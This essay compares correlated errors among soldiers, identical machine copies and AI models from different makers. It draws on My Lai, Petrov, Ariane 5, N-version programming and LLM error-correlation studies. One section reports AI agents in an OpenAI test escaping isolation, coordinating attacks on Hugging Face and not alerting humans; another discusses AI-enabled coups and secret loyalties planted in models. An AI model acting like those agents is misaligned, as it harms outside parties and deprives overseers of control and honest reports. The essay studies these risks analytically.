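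Browning attributes the obedience mainly to pressure within the group. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked looking weak or seeming to reproach them. Browning also draws on Milgram, although he thinks conformity mattered more at Józefów than Trapp's rather weak authority. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because German antisemitism had taught them that killing Jews was right. He thought Browning too readily believed testimony in which the killers excused themselves.

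The disagreement between Browning and Goldhagen affects how far such correlation could spread. If Browning is right, much of it came from group pressure within the battalion, and a unit in which a few respected men refused early might have behaved differently, as Milgram's volunteers did when others refused. If Goldhagen is right, battalions that never met would have acted alike because their members shared a belief. Browning replied that the battalion's 14 Luxembourgers, who had grown up outside Nazi Germany, seem to have behaved much like the Germans. This evidence is thin and only slightly favours group pressure, and a dictatorship's propaganda could still have made both explanations true.

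### How far soldiers' errors spread

Premise 2 is too simple. A better version is that soldiers' errors are weakly correlated when each man relies on what he sees and judges for himself, but can be strongly correlated when men act on a common order, believe the same false report or follow the group. That stronger correlation is usually confined to a unit or a chain of command. It was confined to one company at My Lai in 1968, and to the aircrews and controllers involved when American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in 1994.

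Divisions between units protect an army a good deal from correlated error. Suppose a thousand soldiers serve in ten companies of a hundred, and errors are correlated within each company but independent between companies. If the correlation within each company is 0.21, the army is equivalent to about 46 independent soldiers, and if it is 0.7, to about 14. A thousand machines with a correlation of 0.9 across the whole fleet are equivalent to about 1.1 independent machines. So the argument can hold even if soldiers conform a great deal, as long as the companies do not all conform to the same thing.

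Soldiers sometimes make the same error together. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 transport planes carrying American paratroopers flew over the Allied fleet and beaches in Sicily, soon after a German air raid. The first planes passed safely. Then one machine gun opened fire, and gunners on ships and on shore joined in, although commanders had tried to warn them that the planes were coming. The gunners shot down 23 of the planes. They belonged to different units and services, but they had all just been bombed, and each could see the others' tracer.

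Soldiers can also make the same error without such a chain of events. A badly written rule of engagement affects everyone who trains on it, and propaganda can persuade a whole army that its prisoners deserve to die. A false intelligence report or an order from the top may also reach every unit, as in the bread lorries example. The outcome then depends largely on whether the people who question the order can stop the rest.

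## Whether soldiers, and copies, catch one another's errors

Both parts of Premise 3, that soldiers check one another and that copies do not, are too strong. Soldiers often fail to notice a comrade's error, or notice it and keep quiet, and a second copy can catch some of the first one's errors if it has better information. But people have sometimes stopped an error or a crime that everyone around them was going along with, and identical machines are much less likely to do that.

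### What a check must be able to do

To catch another's error, a soldier or copy must see what is happening, judge it differently from whoever is making the error, and be able to stop the act in time. Suppose a drone operator is about to fire at a bread lorry he has mistaken for a rocket launcher. A comrade in the next valley can't see the lorry. A comrade beside him can, but may make the same mistake. An officer watching on a screen at headquarters recognises the lorry at once, but the missile lands before his call gets through.

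To prevent an error, a checker must see it, recognise it and stop it in time, so his chance of success is the chances of the three steps multiplied together. If he sees 90% of errors, recognises half of those he sees and stops 40% of those he recognises, he prevents 18% of them. Seeing every error would raise that only to 20%, while a switch that always stopped the attack in time would raise it to 45%.

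### How much a dependent checker misses

A checker who has a lot in common with the person he is checking tends to miss the same things. The usual formulas for this dependence come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final 1983). They give the chance that one action fails when the action before it has failed. Here the earlier action is a colleague's decision and the later one is the check. In the formulas, *k* is the chance that the checker misses an error when his check is independent of the colleague's failure. The last two columns assume that *k* is 1%.

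| Dependence | Chance of missing the colleague's error | If *k* is 1% | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Even low dependence between a checker and his colleague lets through six times as many errors as no dependence. A checker who looks 99% reliable when tested alone may catch only half of his colleague's errors.

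All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where *a* is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If the colleague and the checker have the same error rate *p*, the chance that both err is p[a + (1 − a)p]. Putting that into the formula for the error correlation gives

ρ = [ap + (1 − a)p² − p²] / [p(1 − p)] = a.

The degree of dependence equals the correlation ρ, and high dependence means ρ = 0.5. Machines correlated enough to fail together as a fleet are also poor at catching one another's errors. At ρ = 0.9, a second machine misses about nine in ten of the first one's errors.

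The five levels, however, are conventions. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of *a* from the mistakes of students running a simulated nuclear plant. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100% across eight example pairs of actions, and five were about 50% or more. Each depends on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The same student performed both actions in a pair, so the results are weak evidence of how well one person checks another.

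### What a second copy can add

A second copy with the same input will make nearly all the same errors as the first, even if its outputs are partly random. It can catch more of them if it views the scene from a different position. Suppose one in five of a drone's errors comes from a bad angle and the other four come from its program. A copy on the far side of the road may catch nearly all the errors caused by the angle, but it will still miss the 80% caused by the program. If the program classifies every covered load as a launcher, for example, a better view of the load won't correct the error.

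Giving the second copy different instructions can also help. For example, it could be told to look for signs that the lorry is civilian before it approves an attack. If the program can recognise a bakery's name on a lorry but gave it little weight the first time, this might change the answer. It won't help with anything the program never learned to recognise.

Outside information is probably the most useful thing to give a copy that checks another's attacks. A copy with a list of that day's aid convoys could stop an attack on one of them even if its program misjudges the lorries. But a commander who has such a list will want the attacking drone to have it too. The two copies will then have the same information again, and if the list omits a convoy, both will miss it.

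Copies have some advantages over people as checks. A second program can examine a target in a fraction of a second, so it can intervene where a person would be too late. It also need not fear a superior officer or worry about looking weak. But AI agents that exchange messages may still fall in with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list two dangers that apply here. Agents built on similar models can share the same weaknesses, and agents that ought to evaluate a claim separately can instead reinforce one another's errors. The result is a false consensus, which may persuade a commander more than a single report would. (AI models that judge other models' answers can share those models' errors too.)

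### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, about a hundred American soldiers of Charlie Company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Their officers had told them to expect an enemy battalion and that the civilians would have left for market. The soldiers met no resistance but killed hundreds of unarmed villagers that morning. The US Army counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese count is 504.

Most of the men who were told to shoot did so. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, refused when Lieutenant William Calley wanted him to fire into a ditch full of people, and a few others also refused. They recognized the crime, but they didn't stop the men who were willing to shoot.

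Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small observation helicopter over the village with his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. They saw bodies everywhere and soldiers shooting wounded people. When Thompson saw soldiers advancing on villagers hiding in a bunker, he landed between them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting the villagers, and then persuaded the pilots of two larger helicopters to fly about ten people to safety. The crew also rescued a child from the ditch. Thompson reported the killings back at base, and the company was ordered to stop.

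His intervention met all three requirements for a useful check. From the air, he could see that the dead included women and small children and that nobody was firing at the soldiers. He belonged to another unit, so he had not heard the company's briefing or spent weeks losing friends to mines alongside its men. He also had a radio and two armed crewmen. Maples, on the ground, was also armed, but he would have had to turn his weapon on men he lived with.

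By the time Thompson's report took effect, most of the victims were dead. The army then concealed the massacre for more than a year, until Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and other officials. Courts convicted only Calley. My Lai is therefore weak evidence that soldiers reliably check one another, but it shows that an outsider can help stop or expose a massacre. If Thompson's helicopter and the soldiers below had all been machines with a program that classed every villager as an enemy, the helicopter would have made the same error despite its better view.

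### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a warning of five American missiles in 1983, had much less time than Thompson. His screen gave the warning the highest level of reliability. Ground radar showed nothing, but the missiles would still have been too far away for it to detect. Petrov could not launch a counterattack himself. His job was to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

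Besides reasoning from the small number of missiles, Petrov knew as an engineer that the satellite system was new and unreliable. A second copy of the satellite software would have lacked both his reasoning and his knowledge, and it would have made the same mistake about the sunlight. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought somebody else on that shift might have passed on the warning as genuine.

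If Petrov was right about his colleagues, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Variety among officers means that some will question an alarm, whether it is false or true. Petrov later said he had never been certain, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for equally sensible reasons would have left his country with even less time to respond.

Engineers could program a machine to follow Petrov's rule and treat a warning of only a few missiles as a probable malfunction. But they would have to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who discovered it could begin an attack by launching only five missiles. Petrov thought of it during the alarm, after the system had failed in a way its designers hadn't expected.

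### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters were patrolling northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights. They shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Several separate checks should have prevented the shootdown.

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Electronic identification | The helicopters were using the wrong code for the area, and a second system gave the fighters no reliable answer |
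| List of the day's flights | The fighter pilots' copy did not include the helicopters |
| Radar plane | Its crew had spoken to the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters |
| Lead pilot's visual check | He took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds |
| Second pilot's visual check | He did not confirm what kind of helicopters they were |

The last of these is the clearest example of people failing to check one another. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

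In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the sociologist Scott Snook, then an army officer, attributed much of the case to what he called practical drift, in which each group gradually departs from the written procedures because its own way of working is easier. Each group's habits had caused little trouble until they combined that day. The helicopter crews had used the same code inside and outside the zone for years, and nobody had corrected them. The radar plane's crew had come to treat army helicopters as somebody else's responsibility.

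The formulas show how much such links weaken a series of checks. Suppose four people must all fail before a friendly aircraft is lost, and each would fail one time in ten if he worked alone. If their failures were independent, an aircraft would be lost once in 10,000 encounters. With high dependence between each person and the one before him, the chance is 0.1 × 0.55³, or about one in 60. Four copies with the same input would cause a loss once in ten encounters, because the last three would repeat the first one's error.

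So people's errors can come much closer to complete dependence than one would expect from an organisation chart. In this case, however, people had different information. Someone on the radar plane knew that there were helicopters in the area, and one clear warning would probably have saved them. Better procedures could have made use of that knowledge. When every machine runs the same flawed program, there is no such knowledge elsewhere in the fleet to use.

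### When extra guards reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards could backfire.

Adding a part to a system can add a new common-mode failure. A second engine lets an aircraft survive the loss of the first, but each additional engine adds another chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. In a guard force, an insider who works for the terrorists poses the same kind of risk. If one guard in a thousand is such an insider, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of containing one, and a force of a hundred about 10%.

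People may also do less when they know that others are watching, which Sagan called social shirking. The two F-15 pilots came close to this, since each relied on an identification he thought the other had made. People who feel safer because of extra guards may also take more risks, which offsets the protection the guards provide. Sagan called this overcompensation.

A computer model has partly tested Sagan's argument. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated managers who hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The ability to supervise the guards stayed fixed, so a larger force was easier to infiltrate. Ghaffarzadegan reports that security improved at first but declined before it reached the desired level, and that the managers responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline on its own, but it left the force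 more exposed to an insider. These results follow from the model's assumptions, particularly that supervision stays fixed, and the model contains no data from real guard forces.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that a larger force can also protect itself better. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, he notes that a small force may not have enough people for a two-man rule, under which nobody does anything critical alone. Russia's nuclear guards use a three-man rule. If one guard in a thousand is a traitor and terrorists recruit guards separately, a force of a hundred guards who always work in the same pairs has about a one in 20,000 chance of having two traitors in the same pair.

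Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody has hidden a malicious instruction in the program that every drone in a fleet runs. The risk is the same for ten drones as for ten thousand, whereas every added soldier is another possible traitor. But if the program is corrupt, requiring two drones to agree before acting offers no protection, because both have the instruction. That rule would still help if an enemy captured or reprogrammed one drone in the field.

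Shirking is also less of a problem among machines, since a simple program examines a target the same way whether or not a second program will examine it. But designers and commanders can still become less careful. An engineer might accept a less accurate targeting program because another copy must approve each attack, and a commander might give a fleet more freedom because every decision is checked twice.

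Adding a person to approve the machine's decisions may be just as misleading. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that someone whose only job is to approve is no safeguard, because nobody can concentrate on a job that mostly involves doing nothing. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Faults in its software caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator unknowingly repeated the overdose by restarting the machine several times. The operators could stop the treatment, but nothing in the machine's output allowed them to recognise the error.

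### Refusing an order

Soldiers can also check the commander. The law requires them to refuse plainly criminal orders, and a military court rejected Calley's defence that he had only obeyed orders. But My Lai shows that few soldiers may refuse and that their refusal may achieve little.

Whether independent refusals stop a crime depends heavily on how many people the crime needs. Suppose a thousand soldiers receive a criminal order, and each has a 20% chance of refusing it, independently of the others. About 800 will obey. If the crime needs 500 people, it will almost certainly go ahead, and if it needs 900, it will almost certainly fail. Now suppose the order goes to a thousand machines running copies of one program, which has a 20% chance of refusing it. Either all the machines refuse or none do, so the crime has an 80% chance of going ahead whether it needs 500 machines or 900.

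Machines would therefore be better than these soldiers at preventing a massacre that a few hundred people can carry out. Soldiers are the better protection against crimes that need nearly everybody's cooperation, such as ruling a whole country against its will. Soldiers can also expose crimes they took no part in, as Ridenhour did with My Lai, and their refusals can spread. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

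Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators now rely on others, because military force needs personnel and government needs civil servants. If machines can do that work, a leader has fewer people to persuade. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

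The report distinguishes several ways this could happen. A leader could openly order AI systems built to be loyal to him alone. Someone who helps build them could instead give them a secret loyalty, hidden until he needed it. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself, so that nobody else could resist. A secret loyalty is a shared flaw in the sense used here, but one that is triggered deliberately. Soldiers who wanted to plot would have to recruit one another, and any of them might talk. One person who altered a program before thousands of copies went into service would need far fewer accomplices.

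One proposed answer is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025) and warn of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever controls them. If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human conscience, because engineers could test it before the machines went into service, and every copy would refuse to take part in a massacre like the one most of Calley's men carried out.

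A coup is usually also a dispute about who the lawful government is. If a president declares an emergency and the highest court rules against him, a machine that follows the law will obey whichever of them its designers chose years earlier. Somebody must also have the power to correct the program, and whoever has it could remove the requirement to follow the law. A state could require several institutions to approve every change, so that the president could not act alone. That would restore some of the protection that comes from needing other people's cooperation, although the people needed would be a handful of officials instead of an army.

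Copies would also share a mistaken refusal to fire. If an enemy painted a red cross on every command post, the whole fleet might hold its fire, whereas some soldiers would notice the guns on the roof.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of what copies do when others like them break the rules. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on a set of hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with their tasks.

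Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

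The agents probably joined more readily than the figure of 700 out of 1,200 suggests, because the 1,200 include every agent that used the board over several days. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

Many agents took part in the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task or questioning whether it was ethical. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. The agents' situation resembles that of Milgram's volunteers and the men at Józefów, though this doesn't show that the agents felt any similar pressure.

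A few agents objected. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on with the rest of the attack. A third had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents to consent. One of them vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied. The agent that vetoed the email had probably joined the attack itself.

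The veto shows that one agent can stop another, even when both probably run the same model. Unlike the agent that asked, the one that replied only had to decide whether the email was acceptable. This fits the idea that a copy can be a better check when its instructions differ. But the agents used vetoes mainly to coordinate their work, and did not always take them seriously. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

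No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that found an exposed key posted a warning on the message board, where only other agents would read it. Like a soldier who quietly walks away from a massacre, the agent that refused to join therefore had little effect on the attack.

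The 90% does not measure the share of copies that would join in a war crime. The agents were taking a hacking test that included many impossible problems, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat, and an OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in some situations. There was also no human comparison group. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so it may have missed some objections or made others sound more principled than they were.

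OpenAI set the dates and questions for the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits, and one said nobody should call the result independent. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

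A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about a tenth of the message board transcripts but only about a twentieth of the attackers. Its copies may have been less willing to join, or fewer of them may have been running when the attack began. Both models came from the same company, and no copy of either told a human what was happening.

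## Whether spare copies, different programs and different AI models fail independently

Both models behind the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, so it isn't surprising that their copies behaved alike. An army could instead use programs from rival teams or AI models from rival companies, in the hope that no single flaw would affect them all. Researchers have tested this approach since the 1980s and found that separately made programs err together less often than copies, but much more often than if their errors were independent.

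### Two guidance units with one fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two units with identical hardware and software that measured its position and motion. One guided the rocket while the other ran as a backup. About 37 seconds after the main engine began to ignite, the backup shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The European Space Agency's announcement (copy kept by the University of Bielefeld) attributed this to specification and design errors in the units' software.

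The fault lay in a function that aligned the units before launch. It "served a purpose only before lift-off", according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, but it kept running during the flight, and engineers had left it out of their simulations. They had carried the software over from Ariane 4, which builds up horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, a number that depended on this speed grew too large for the space the program allowed for it. The designers had mainly worried about random hardware faults, so they had programmed each unit to shut down after an error of this kind and let the other take over, which would have saved the rocket if a chip had failed.

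The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. Most shared flaws on record have only stopped machines. The guidance units also stopped, but the computer that relied on them kept steering the rocket.

Engineers often use the beta-factor model to account for shared causes of failure. It divides a unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every unit at once. The shared fraction is β. If each unit fails in 1% of missions and β is 0.1, a shared cause disables all the units in 0.1% of missions, and each unit fails separately in 0.9%. Two units therefore both fail in about 0.1% + (0.9%)², or 0.108%, of missions.

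| Number of units | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

A third unit would cut the risk by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but with shared causes it cuts the risk by about 7%. Halving β would cut the risk by almost half. When failures are rare, β is nearly equal to the error correlation ρ, which is 0.099 in this example.

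The value of β depends on what goes wrong. Parts tend to wear out at different times, so spare hardware can make a system much more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this doesn't immediately follow for software. Three flight computers in one drone protect it well against a burnt-out chip, but β is close to one for a fault in the program that all three run, so the spares add almost no protection against it.

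Copies can gain a little independence if each receives the same information in a different form. Many programs fail only under very specific conditions, so a small change to the input may avoid the failure. If the F-22s failed because longitude jumps by 360 degrees near the date line, a second copy that measured longitude from Tokyo instead of Greenwich would not have reached the jump until it was over the Atlantic. Changing the form of the input would have done little for Ariane 501, where the speed itself was higher than the program allowed.

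### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Copies of a program share its design faults, so in the 1970s Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write the program from one specification and the finished versions run together and vote. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a hundred, two or more fail together on only about one input in 3,400. Avizienis suggested that voting might make up for skipping some of the usual testing of each version.

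Eckhardt and Lee explained in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985) why separate teams do not guarantee independent errors. Some inputs are harder than others. For any input, let θ be the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on a given input with probability θ², and averaging this over all inputs gives

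P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of the vehicles a drone meets look so much like rocket launchers that half of all programs would misjudge them, and no program misjudges the rest. A typical program then errs on 0.5% of vehicles. Two programs would both misjudge one vehicle in 400, a hundred times the rate of one in 40,000 expected if they erred independently. The correlation between their errors is about 0.5, so by the formula for the effective number, a thousand separately written programs would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

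Although nobody in this example copied anyone else's work, the programs make mistakes on the same vehicles because those vehicles are hard for all of them. Similarly, Milgram's volunteers tended to obey together when they all faced the same situation.

Littlewood and Miller later considered teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes a similar result for a program and its checker, with a covariance in place of the variance:

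P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose some programs recognise launchers in ordinary camera images and others recognise them by their heat. 1% of vehicles fool half of the camera programs, and a different 1% fool half of the heat programs. If no vehicle belongs to both groups, a camera program and a heat program never err on the same vehicle, so they fail together less often than independent programs would.

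This advantage is easy to lose. If just 2% of the vehicles that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, the programs err together twice as often as independent ones would. A lorry carrying a long, hot generator, for example, might fool both.

### The launch-interceptor experiments

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, a simplified problem in missile defence. Each program had to check 15 conditions, many geometric, on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

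Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

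Even that comparison understates the dependence, because most of the 115 expected cases are chance overlaps with one very bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. That program was not among the 13 written in Pascal. If those 13 had failed independently, fewer than three joint failures would be expected, but there were 419.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Suppose two points are 10 kilometres apart and the third is 1 kilometre to the side of the midpoint between them. A circle with a radius of 5 kilometres contains all three, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13 kilometres. If the limit is 6 kilometres, these programs answer no when the correct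 answer is yes.

The same mistake appeared in different languages and in programs written by different companies' agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The students' joint failures in 1986 also came largely from a few errors in geometry. This suggests that parts of the problem itself are hard for people as well as AI.

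A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Using separate teams offers little protection against this, because they all work from the same document. An unclear sentence in the rules of engagement could mislead five suppliers in the same way.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote.

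| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Average failures in a million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting removed the worst results but did much less about the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all eighteen failed on the same 419 inputs, a group of three would fail on those inputs whenever it contained at least two of the eighteen. That is true of 31% of groups, and it would give an average of about 131 failures, almost exactly the result in the table. On this reading, voting in groups of three reduced the chance of being wrong because of the shared mistake only from 38%, for a single program chosen at random, to 31%.

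Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures and groups of three about 136. If more than half of the programs had contained the geometric mistake, voting groups would have made it more often than single programs.

None of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. An army that had bought only from Codex would have had a uniform fleet without this mistake and done better than one that mixed suppliers. But it could not have known this from the acceptance tests, since all 48 programs had passed them.

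The experiment covers a single problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so another run might give different numbers. Ghanem cites a second repetition from 2026 that also found substantial joint failure. Ghanem also cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same kinds of error.

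Researchers have long disputed whether several versions of a program are worth their cost. The software researcher Les Hatton argued that a developer who can afford several versions should build them, because even correlated versions are likely to be more reliable together than one good version. His critics replied that he had assumed the benefit of voting would keep growing as the single versions improved, and that published data cast doubt on this. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) notes that engineers have nonetheless used the method in some mission-critical systems.

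### AI models from different companies

Those programs followed rules that a person or an AI agent had written. A program that recognises targets is more likely to learn from examples, and two companies may train their models on many of the same examples. Most of the evidence on whether such models err together comes from language models, which researchers can test on thousands of questions at little cost.

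*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

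A few pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying both would have added almost no variety.

The 60% leaves out how often two models are wrong together, so it is not an error correlation. It also means little for a weapon that can only fire or hold fire, because two programs that are both wrong always agree when only one wrong answer is possible. The important quantity for such a weapon is ρ, which depends on how often the errors coincide.

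Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly the errors of language models are correlated. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up easily, collected about 2.5 million answers and compared each with the true value. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of thirty different models would count as about 1.7.

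The errors followed the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee described. On any one question, the answers of separate copies varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was often wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Averaging the answers of thirty copies removed the small variation but left the large shared error, so the average error fell by only 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, it would have fallen by at least 74%.

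Letting the copies discuss their answers didn't help much either. After two rounds in groups of five, their disagreement had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was essentially unchanged.

A group of five different models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for groups of copies of a single one of them. But no mixture did significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model, so choosing the best model mattered more than combining several. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only fairly small, openly available models and turned off extended reasoning, so the strongest current models might behave differently.

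Forecasts of real events give a higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, all now old, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from research published in 2014.

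The two figures are hard to compare, so the contrast supports the argument against machines less strongly than it seems to. Spiro calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said almost exactly 50% every time would have errors with a correlation close to 1, even if they shared no bias. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict. The human figure also comes from different forecasts, and a fair test would give people and models the same questions.

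Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes during training, though excluding the questions where this looked likely left the correlation at 0.78.

Spiro's results also suggest that models from rival companies share errors partly because they all learned from human writing. Across five subjects, including health and technology, the models overestimated the chances of events in much the same pattern as people had before ChatGPT appeared. Five subjects provide only weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, a human supervisor may share some of the models' errors too.

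### The limit on what more models can add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how far any number of correlated models can reduce error. They assume that each model has a hidden score on every question, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and that it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have a correlation *r* and each model errs with probability ε, even the best way of combining infinitely many models still errs with probability

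Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The average *r* among 12 models was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. If each model errs 1% of the time, the formula gives a combined error rate for infinitely many models of about 0.08% when *r* is 0.55. When *r* is 0.90, the combined rate is 0.7%, which is hardly better than a single model's 1%.

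The hidden correlation is always higher than the correlation of the errors, ρ. If models err half the time, hidden correlations of 0.55 and 0.90 correspond to ρ of about 0.37 and 0.71, and ρ is lower still when errors are rarer. The hidden correlations therefore don't contradict the 0.59 for estimates or the 0.77 for forecasts, but they aren't the right values to put directly into the formula for the effective number.

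Combining models barely improved accuracy on the medical questions. The most accurate single model was wrong about 17% of the time, and the best group of five was wrong 16.3% of the time. The method used to choose this group gave priority to strong models from different companies. A method that put more weight on variety selected weak models and did worse.

### Better models and rival suppliers

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that models don't share errors mainly because they are poor, since the problem would then shrink as they improved.

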